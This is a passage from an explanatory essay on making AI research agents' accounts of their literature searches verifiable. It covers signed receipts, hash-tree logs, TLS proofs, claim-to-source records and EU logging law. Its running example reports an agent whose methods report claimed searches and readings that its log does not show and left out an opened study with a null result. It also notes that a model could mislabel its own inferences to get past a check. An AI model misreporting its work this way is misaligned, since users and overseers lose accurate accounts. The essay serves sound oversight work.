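These numbers should be treated with some caution. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six rates average 87%. The two figures should agree, because there were 200 cases of each type. None of the six rates corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 200 either. The errors were also artificial, and Basu acknowledges that real ones may be subtler. NabaOS also relies on the model to label each claim, for instance as a tool's output or its own inference, so a model could get some of its inferences past the check by mislabeling them.

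Maxwell got worse results from a similar check on 60 responses from two models that had made real tool calls. The software caught 25 of the 26 responses with unsupported claims, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 honest ones. Seven of these false alarms were sentences in which the agent said that it had tried something and failed. Such a grader would penalise "I tried to open the trial but could not", an admission that a methods report should contain. The sample is small and the two systems differ, so the comparison with Basu's 4% is only suggestive. Maxwell's result does show that genuine receipts don't guarantee a correct verdict on the prose. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) attempts a separate task, linking a receipt to a particular sentence of the synthesis.

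#### The case against zero-knowledge proofs

Basu argues that receipts suit interactive agents better than *zero-knowledge proofs* do. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that it ran a computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. An AI company could use one to prove that a particular model produced an answer, without having to publish the model.

Part of the argument against these proofs is that they are slow. According to Basu, one such system needs minutes per query and another is thousands of times slower than running the model. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) reports about 15 seconds per token for a network with only 61,000 parameters, while modern language models have billions. At these speeds, a proof for a large model would be impractical even for research agents, where delay may matter less because users already wait for a report.

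Basu's other, more fundamental objection is that a model can compute a false sentence correctly. Even a perfect proof that a certain model wrote "I searched ERIC" would not show whether the harness ever sent ERIC a query.

The objection is sound, but NabaOS's receipts don't show which model wrote the answer, so unlike a zero-knowledge proof, they could not reveal that the operator had substituted a cheaper model. Basu accepts that the two methods address different threats and suggests that a developer could combine them.

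### Detecting later changes with a hash tree

Even if every receipt has a valid signature, the operator can still delete one. An *append-only log* makes deletions detectable, because it lets people check that the operator has only added entries at the end. Such logs usually use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, as do the public logs of website certificates that web browsers rely on.

Suppose a log has four entries: a search, the opening of a cited page, the opening of the study that found no effect, and a failed attempt to open a page. The harness hashes each entry to get $h_1$ to $h_4$. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and does the same with the two results. With $H$ for the hash function and $\Vert$ for joining two texts end to end,

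$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \Vert h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \Vert h_4), \qquad R_4 = H(h_{12} \Vert h_{34}).$$

The top hash $R_4$, called the *root*, depends on every entry. The operator sends it to the rater as soon as the run ends.

If the rater later wants to know whether the third entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies the entry and two hashes, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The rater then:

1. hashes the entry to get $h_3$;
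2. combines $h_3$ with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$;
3. combines $h_{12}$ with $h_{34}$ and compares the result with the stored root $R_4$.

If the two match, the entry was in the log when the operator sent the root. If the operator has changed a single character of the entry since then, $h_3$ will be different and so will everything computed from it. The rater doesn't need to see the other three entries, which helps if they are confidential.

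Such an *inclusion proof* grows slowly with the log, needing at most $\log_2 n$ hashes, rounded up, for a log with $n$ entries. The full breakfast log has 18 tool calls, and since 18 lies between $2^4$ and $2^5$, five hashes are always enough. A log with a million entries needs at most 20. Maxwell generated inclusion proofs for 200 receipts and then altered each receipt. The software accepted all 200 proofs and rejected all 200 altered receipts. This result follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the program works as designed.

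This works only if the rater receives the root early enough. An operator who first sends the root along with the disputed entry could already have rebuilt the whole tree around a false entry.

#### What a consistency proof adds

A *consistency proof* shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. An inclusion proof doesn't show this, because it concerns only one entry and one root.

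Suppose the log grows from four entries to six. The new entries have the joint hash $h_{56}$, and the new root is

$$R_6 = H(R_4 \Vert h_{56}).$$

A rater who kept $R_4$ needs only $h_{56}$ to check that the new root follows from the old one. If the operator had removed the study that found no effect and rebuilt the tree, it could not have found a hash connecting $R_4$ to the new root. An inclusion proof for the first search would not have exposed the deletion, because that search would still be in the rebuilt tree.

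A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and send different roots to different people. Figuera's proposed protocol guards against this by having independent witnesses sign each root.

#### Calls that were never logged

A hash tree can't reveal a call that the harness never recorded. If the operator configures the harness to skip failed attempts to open a page, the breakfast log will have 15 entries instead of 18, and every inclusion and consistency proof will still succeed. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the harness would give the next number to the next call it records.

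Even logged entries may not all reach the rater. Figuera notes that a log's operator can return ten receipts when there are twenty, and each of the ten will pass every check. An honest operator can also leave out receipts if its index doesn't cover the field the rater searches by. Figuera suggests three remedies: a signed statement that the returned set is complete for a log of a given size, a download of the whole log, or copies of the receipts in several independent logs. These help with withheld entries, but for calls that nobody logged, the rater needs evidence from a party outside the operator's control.

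### Receipts from the service that received the call

Every search involves a party other than the agent, the service that answers it, and Figuera proposes that this service sign a receipt. In the protocol, Sello, a service that receives a call from an agent records the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time. It encrypts this record so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public log. The owner can later find the receipts, check the signatures and decrypt the contents.

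The service needs the owner's public key for the encryption, and a compromised agent could try to supply a false one. Sello therefore puts the key inside the signed token that authorises the agent to use the service. If the agent changes the key, the token's signature no longer matches.

Neither the agent nor its operator holds the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. If ERIC issued Sello receipts, a user could check the claim "I searched ERIC" without help from the company that sold the agent. A missing receipt would count against the claim only if ERIC issued one for every call and the user had received all of them.

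The user still has to trust the service. A search provider could sign a false list of results, or help the operator by signing a receipt for a search that never happened. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest, and notes that a false account is harder to maintain when several independent services would have had to record the events it describes. The arrangement also loses much of its value when the same company runs both the agent and the search tool, as Anthropic does when Claude uses the company's own web search, because a receipt from that tool would be another statement by the operator.

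Sello is a published protocol with working code, but by Figuera's own account its adoption in 2026 is "zero". The obstacle is that services have nothing to gain by issuing receipts, not the computing required. A receipt takes up less than half a kilobyte, and on a laptop it took about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 milliseconds to check, not counting the time to send it to a public log. Figuera hopes that regulation, or payment systems that require a receipt before money changes hands, will give services a reason to issue them.

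### Proofs of what a website served

An outsider can obtain evidence of what a website served even if the site doesn't issue receipts. When a harness opens a page whose address begins with "https", a protocol called TLS encrypts the connection and lets the harness verify that the page came from the right site and that nobody altered it on the way. The harness can't simply prove this to a rater, because the site and the harness share the same secret key and the site doesn't sign the page. The harness could therefore invent a page and a matching record of the connection, as TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains. HMAC receipts have the same weakness, since anyone who can check them can also forge them. *DECO* (2019) described the problem for TLS and proposed a cryptographic solution.

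The open-source project TLSNotary develops software that solves the problem by adding a witness, called a notary. The harness and the notary jointly play the visitor's part in the connection, so the harness never has sole control of the secret key. The harness can read the page, but the notary can't. At the end, the notary signs a fingerprint of the data and a statement that the connection took place. The operator can then show a rater all or part of the page, and the rater can check it against what the notary signed.

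The notary has to take part while the connection is open, so nobody can produce such a proof for a search that has already run. A developer has to decide before the run which pages will need one.

A rater who acts as the notary doesn't have to trust anyone else about the connection. But the rater will usually arrive later and have to trust someone else's notary, who could conspire with the operator to invent the whole exchange. TLSNotary suggests getting signatures from several independent notaries, so that the operator would have to corrupt more than one. The proof also can't establish that the page is truthful or that the model read it. Grigor and colleagues warn that an operator could present an old proof as new unless the system adds a reliable timestamp. If a web page had changed since the proof was made, the operator could pass off last year's version as the current one.

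#### Costs and readiness

The proofs add a lot of data traffic. TLSNotary estimated that, with an upgrade planned for 2025, the visitor would upload about 25 MB per connection, plus 10 MB for each kilobyte sent and 40 KB for each kilobyte received. A one-kilobyte request for a 100-kilobyte page would therefore require uploading about 39 MB. At that rate, proofs for the nine pages in the breakfast example would require about 350 MB.

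Grigor and colleagues measured the delays when an agent uses such proofs for its calls to a language model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a short exchange took 1.8 seconds without a proof and 2.5 seconds with one. By the 32nd message of a conversation, the time with a proof had risen to 6.6 seconds, because each request repeats the conversation so far. Separate web pages shouldn't cause the same growth, but many are too large for the public notary in the experiment, which accepted only 16 KB of incoming data per session. The researchers' own notaries accepted 64 KB.

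Grigor and colleagues also tested a faster alternative, which sends the request through a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a processor that can certify which program it is running. This added only about 1–20% to the delay. However, the sealed program handles the data in readable form, and the rater has to trust the chip's maker. They recommend this method for public data, which would cover most of what a literature search opens, though not necessarily a user's confidential queries.

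Proofs of served content are further along than receipts from services, since the software exists and people can run it on ordinary websites without the sites' cooperation, but it isn't yet a routine tool. In May 2026, PSE, the Ethereum research group behind TLSNotary, still listed a production-ready version as planned for the second half of the year. Support for TLS 1.3, the newer version of the protocol, was on hold. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy task force, also notes that changes to a site's layout can break the software that extracts the relevant data. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that attaches proofs to its decisions, so the method can work for agents, but a research agent opens many more kinds of page.

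### Archived copies

The simplest independent check on the log is a web archive. The Wayback Machine, which Rao and colleagues used to test whether cited addresses had ever existed, fetches pages itself and stores them with the date. If the text in the retrieval log matches an archived copy from about the same time, the operator or search provider is much less likely to have altered it. A harness could also have the archive save each page as the agent opens it, so that a copy exists from that day.

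Checking the log against a public web archive needs no new cryptography, and such archives have saved and dated pages for decades. The rater has to trust the archive to store pages faithfully and date them correctly. The bigger difficulty is that archives can't save pages behind a login or a paywall, and some sites block them. A site may also show different content to different visitors, so a mismatch between the log and the archived page doesn't prove that anyone falsified the log.

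The hash of an archived page probably won't match the output hash on a receipt. A new advert or a different date at the top of the page changes the hash completely, and many harnesses extract the text before passing it on. So raters have to compare the passages that matter, such as the sentence with the attendance figure.

An archived copy of a page is independent of the agent's run, so it can't show that the agent opened the page. To confirm that it did, the rater still needs the harness's record or a receipt from the site that served the page.

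## Tying each claim to its source and its run

A sentence in a synthesis may have no connection to the page it cites or to the accompanying log, even when both are genuine. Suppose the school breakfast synthesis states that breakfasts raised attendance by two percentage points, and cites a trial. A rater finds the trial online and confirms from the log that the harness opened nine pages. Neither check shows that this run produced the sentence, because neither the citation nor the log links the sentence to the run. The operator might have copied it from an earlier run, an editor might have added it later, or the agent might have read an older version of the page with a different figure.

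### A joint record

*Actions with Receipts*, by Miaobo Hu and colleagues, proposes a record that ties the two together. For each claim, the harness stores:

- the exact sentence and its position in the agent's answer;
- the passage that the sentence relies on, with its position in the source;
- the version of the source, and whether the agent had permission to read it;
- a hash of everything the agent did, in order, up to and including the answer.

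The harness then combines these parts into one hash. Apart from a fixed label at the start, the formula is

$$D = H(D_{\text{run}} \,\Vert\, h_c \,\Vert\, \rho_c \,\Vert\, H_R \,\Vert\, H_m).$$

Here $D_{\text{run}}$ is the hash of the ordered actions, $h_c$ is the hash of the sentence, and $\rho_c$ is the sentence's position. $H_R$ is the hash of the source references, and $H_m$ is the hash of a file that identifies the run and the collection of sources it used.

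To check a record, a program extracts the text at the stored position in the answer and compares it with the sentence in the record. It then rereads the passage in the stored copy of the source and recomputes all the hashes. If someone has moved the record to another sentence, another run or another version of the page, at least one of these checks should fail.

Hu and colleagues tested this by tampering with valid records in ten ways, 128 times each. The check detected 1,275 of the 1,280 substitutions (99.6%) and wrongly rejected 0.3% of valid records. The five misses are surprising because any real change should alter a hash. They may have occurred because the substituted item was identical to the original.

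Weaker records did much worse on the same kinds of substitution:

| Record | Claim moved to another place | Record swapped in from another run | Source version swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation only | 10.9% | 2.3% | 64.1% |
| Log only | 3.1% | 57.8% | 8.6% |
| Citation and separate log | 18.0% | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| Citation and log with the same run number | 22.7% | 94.5% | 71.1% |
| Joint record | 99.2% | 99.2% | 100% |

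Adding a run number to both the citation and the log takes almost no effort and catches most swaps between runs. It barely helps when someone moves a claim, probably because the number stays correct if the claim moves within the same run. Catching such a move requires recording the sentence and its position.

#### Seven properties

Hu and colleagues divided the guarantee into seven properties and removed the check for each one in turn. The last two columns show how often the system detected the matching kind of tampering with and without that check.

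| Property | What it would establish for the breakfast synthesis | With check | Without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim binding | The sentence appears at the stated position in this run's answer | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| Source binding | The quoted passage appears in the stored page | 100% | 3.9% |
| Order of actions | Nobody has added, removed or reordered searches and page openings | 100% | 2.3% |
| Separation from grading | The agent did not see the rater's answer key | 100% | 1.6% |
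| Replay from storage | Another person can load the saved record and get the same result | 99.2% | 4.7% |
| Rerun | The same agent, run again, takes the same actions | 98.4% | 6.3% |
| Version and access | The page is the version the agent received, and the agent was allowed to read it | 100% | 2.3% |

A large drop is expected when the only check for a certain kind of tampering is removed. The more useful result is that the other six checks did not make up for the missing one, so a developer who skips one to save effort creates a gap.

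The rerun property is the hardest to apply to literature searches. The agents in these tests worked with fixed copies of their sources, whereas a web search may return different pages tomorrow. A developer could give the stored search results to a new run of the model, but if it acted differently, that would show only that the model's behavior varies between runs.

#### What the joint record takes for granted

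The method assumes that the harness records events accurately, because the joint hash, like a signed receipt, can't reveal an entry that was false from the start. Hu and colleagues state this assumption and leave authenticating the entries to other tools, such as the signed logs described in the previous section.

Their claims were also simpler than most sentences in a synthesis. In the basic test of 128 questions, the claim was just the title of the top-ranked document, copied into the answer. A sentence such as "breakfasts raised attendance in both rural and urban schools" might rely on two studies. Under the paper's rule for claims with several passages, the sentence passes if any one passage supports it, so a rural study alone might be enough for it to pass. A developer of a research agent would have to split such sentences into separate claims before checking them.

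### Integrity and support

A joint record establishes *integrity*, meaning that the record is unaltered and belongs to this run. Whether the source bears out the claim is a separate question, called *support*. Hu and colleagues keep the two results separate, and their tests show why. In 144 trials, they damaged a record's structure, for example by changing a quote or the order of events, and the system rejected all 144. In another 16, they left the structure intact but used a misleading claim that shared many words with its source, and the system accepted all 16.

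It accepted them because its simplest test of support only counts words. A claim passes if at least half of its distinct words occur in the cited passage. Suppose the breakfast synthesis contains the sentence "School breakfasts raised attendance by two percentage points", and the cited page reads: "Attendance rose by two percentage points in the poorest schools and did not change in the others." Five of the sentence's eight words occur in the passage, so it passes.

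Every part of the joint record could be correct in this case. The agent opened the page, the passage is there word for word, the version is right, and the sentence comes from this run. But a user who relies on that sentence to fund breakfasts in every school may see no effect in most of them.

Better tests of support exist, but none that Hu and colleagues tried is reliable enough to use without supervision. They compared five tests on 384 pairs of claims and passages. Two people had labelled each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements.

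| Test of support | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record, with no test of meaning | 93.8% | 1.0% |
| Word overlap | 32.3% | 11.5% |
| Model trained to judge whether one text follows from another | 14.6% | 13.0% |
| General language model as judge | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| Word overlap plus rules about numbers, names, dates and opposites | 7.3% | 14.6% |

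The first row matters most to a rater, because someone who took a valid record as proof of support would have accepted nearly all the unsupported claims. The rules in the last row reject a claim if it contains a number, name or date that the passage lacks, or if the claim and the passage contain opposite words from a list of 23 pairs, such as "opened" and "closed". These rules did best here, but they would probably accept the breakfast sentence, because its only number is in the passage and its error is a missing condition. On types of error that the researchers had held back while developing the rules, the rules accepted 9.4% of unsupported claims and the language model accepted 12.5%.

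Support can also fail when a citation names the wrong document in a chain of sources. Ouilhet Olmos's personal agent took a claim from one of its own syntheses but credited a note on a book. He responded with what he calls an evidence contract. For each claim, it lists the document that supplied the claim and the source that the answer credits in separate fields. It also lists who wrote the intermediate document, whether the harness retrieved the credited source, how many steps lie between that source and the answer, and what the reader can do if the chain is wrong. If a record names only the credited source, the reader cannot discover that the claim came from somewhere else.

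### A minimum record for an AI synthesis

The checks discussed so far require a record with at least the following entries.

| Entry | What it has to contain | What a rater can settle with it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The model, the harness, the search tool, their settings and the instructions | Whether a later run used the same system |
| Queries | The full text, the tool and the time, including those of sub-agents | Whether the agent searched ERIC |
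| Results | Every address returned, with the excerpt the model saw | Whether the agent ever came across a study |
| Page openings | Every attempt, with its outcome and any error | Whether "20 studies in full" is possible |
| Source text | The text that reached the model after any filtering, with a hash and the time of retrieval | Whether the model saw a study's limitations |
| Screening decisions | The decision, the criterion and a quoted passage, recorded before the synthesis | Whether six exclusions took place |
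| Links from claims to passages | The sentence, the passage, the document that supplied the claim and the source credited | Whether the source bears out the sentence |
| Later edits | Any change to the synthesis after the run, and who made it | Whether the agent wrote the sentence |

The harness can write most of these entries without the model's help. The model has to supply the reasons for the screening decisions and usually the links too, because only the model can report which passage it meant to rely on. Code can then confirm that the quoted passage is in the source text and that the sentence is in the synthesis. The model may still choose a plausible passage after writing the sentence, so a link shows where a reader can check the claim, but not necessarily where the model got it.

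Leaving out one entry can undermine others. If the versions are missing, for example, a rater who reruns the breakfast question and gets a different selection of studies can't tell whether the company has updated the model since the first run.

### A methods report generated from the log

With such a record, the model no longer has to report its own numbers. A program can fill them in from the log and leave only the reasons to the model. The breakfast agent's original report claimed three databases, 60 screened studies, 20 read in full and 6 rejected for weak design. Generated from the log, the report would look like this:

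| Part | Text | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 6 calls to one general web search tool, which returned 60 results covering 44 distinct pages | Code |
| Reading | 12 attempts to open a page, of which 9 succeeded and 3 failed | Code |
| Citations | 14 sources: 8 opened, 5 seen only as search excerpts, 1 not found in the log | Code |
| Opened but not cited | 1 page, with its title and address | Code |
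| Screening decisions recorded during the run | None | Code |
| Reason for not citing the opened page | "The study's design was weak." | Model, after the search; unconfirmed |

The generated version leaves out the false claims about ERIC and the 20 studies because no log entries correspond to them. It also includes facts that the model omitted, because the template always has a line for pages that were opened but not cited, and the model can't delete that line. The program has no record that the uncited page reports no effect, but it lists the page's title and address, so the reader can find out in a minute.

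The numbers depend on the accuracy of the log and the template. If the harness doesn't record failed openings, the report will show none, and readers will probably trust it more than they would trust a model. A template that called the 60 results "studies" would repeat the model's mistake in every report. The model's reasons may also seem more credible beside verified figures, so the last row needs its warning.

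If code supplies every number in the report, developers can no longer compare the report with the log to learn whether the model would have described its search honestly. To measure or train honesty, they still have to ask the model for its own account, even if users never see it.

### What PRISMA-LLM asks authors to report

*PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) analyses 888 papers on review automation and proposes a checklist of 16 items to disclose when using AI in a systematic review. The checklist is meant to be used alongside PRISMA 2020, and a log could fill in some of its items automatically.

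| What the checklist asks for | Could a log supply it? |
|---|---|
| Model, version, provider, access date and interface | Yes |
| Prompts, instructions and settings | Yes |
| Documents supplied, and how software split or shortened them | Yes, if it holds the text that reached the model |
| How many records AI, people or both processed | Yes, if people enter their decisions in the same system |
| Failed extractions and parsing errors | Yes |
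| Wrongly excluded studies and invented content | No, someone has to compare the output with a trusted reference |
| How much of the output people checked, and how they settled disagreements | Only if they did this in software that keeps a log |
| Why the authors used AI, the limitations, and competing interests | No |

The checklist adds technical detail in five levels. An agent that searches on its own, like the one in the breakfast example, belongs to level 4, which covers retrieval sources, the agent's actions and how it handles failures. Level 5 is for systems with several agents and includes audit logs across all of the agents. Zabaleta and Lin stress that the levels measure complexity, not risk. A simple tool that decides without human review which studies to exclude may need more testing than an elaborate one that only drafts text.

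Missing evaluation is one of the main gaps in work on review automation. Of the papers since 2023 that used software products for it, 38.0% reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of those that used language models. A log wouldn't fix this, because an evaluation needs evidence of what the tool should have done, and a log records only what it did.

*PRISMA-LLM* is not an official extension of PRISMA and hasn't yet had a formal consensus process or user testing. It also assumes that human authors take responsibility for the review. But when a user asks an agent about school breakfasts, perhaps nobody has checked the synthesis they get, and the accurate entry under human oversight would then be "none".

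### Costs and access

The joint record takes little time to compute and little space to store. In tests by Hu and colleagues, each record took up about 1.9 kilobytes, on top of 11.2 kilobytes for the log of the run. The harness wrote and checked each record in less than a millisecond, while rerunning the agent took about 17 seconds. Recording didn't change the agents' task completion rate.

The text of the sources takes up far more space than the citation records. Records for the 14 citations in the breakfast synthesis would need about 26 kilobytes, while nine source pages of 100 kilobytes each would need 900 kilobytes. This amount is trivial for one user, but a company with a million such runs a day would add 900 gigabytes each day before compression.

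Copyright may be a greater obstacle than disk space, because a full record contains copies of other people's articles. Zabaleta and Lin ask authors to share audit logs and outputs only "when legally and ethically possible", and to report any limits from copyright, privacy or a provider's terms of service. A developer could keep only the quoted passage and a hash of the page. The rater could use the hash to check whether a copy found elsewhere is identical, but if the page has changed and no copy survives, the rater has only the quote. In the example above, a quote that ended after "two percentage points" would leave out that the effect was limited to the poorest schools.

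Search queries can reveal private information. A series of searches on a rare disease may disclose a diagnosis, and a lawyer's searches may disclose a client's strategy. Hu and colleagues warn that records can contain sensitive text and identifiers that link back to people. They recommend restricting access, collecting less data and limiting how long anyone keeps it. The last two conflict with verification, since a rater can't check a record that the operator never collected or has already deleted.

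These conflicts are easier to manage if different people see different parts. Every reader of the breakfast synthesis could receive the generated methods report. A rater could also see the queries and page openings, without the user's name, and an auditor bound by confidentiality could read the stored pages. A hash tree makes this practical because the operator can prove that one entry is genuine without revealing the rest. The user should probably receive a complete copy, so the operator isn't the only one holding the evidence.

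Developers of research agents don't usually publish records of their agents' runs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems, most of them for research on AI and machine learning. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run for only 38%. An outsider can use the code to run a system again, but can't tell from it what the agent did in the run that produced a particular synthesis.

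### Whether the law requires a log

The logging duty in the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and credit decisions. Under *Article 12*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and oversee its operation.

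The duty doesn't apply yet. Under the original timetable, stand-alone high-risk systems had to comply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance weren't ready. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cooley also lists a date of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

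Most literature searches will probably fall outside the duty. The classification depends on the use the provider intends, so an agent that summarises research on school breakfasts isn't high-risk just because the subject is schools. The closest case is legal research for judges. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives two examples. A system that analyses the facts of a case, selects relevant precedents and suggests how they apply is high-risk. A search engine for case law that accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises the results is exempt, because it performs only a narrow procedural task. These boundaries could change, since the Commission's guidelines on classification were a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

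Article 12 requires much less than the minimum record above, even for the systems it covers. Only certain biometric systems must log specific items, including the start and end of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article states the purposes of logging but not what the logs must contain. It doesn't mention queries, failed attempts to open pages or links from sentences to sources, and it gives readers of a system's output no right to see the log.

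*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a technical log of tool calls, model versions and errors would not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. It proposes also recording who had authority at each stage, when a person checked the work and who made the final decision. For a judge with a research agent, this would mean logging both whether the agent opened the precedents and whether the judge reviewed them. This is one interpretation of the law, and no provider has to follow it. For now, a user who wants a verifiable record of a literature search has to find a company that offers one.
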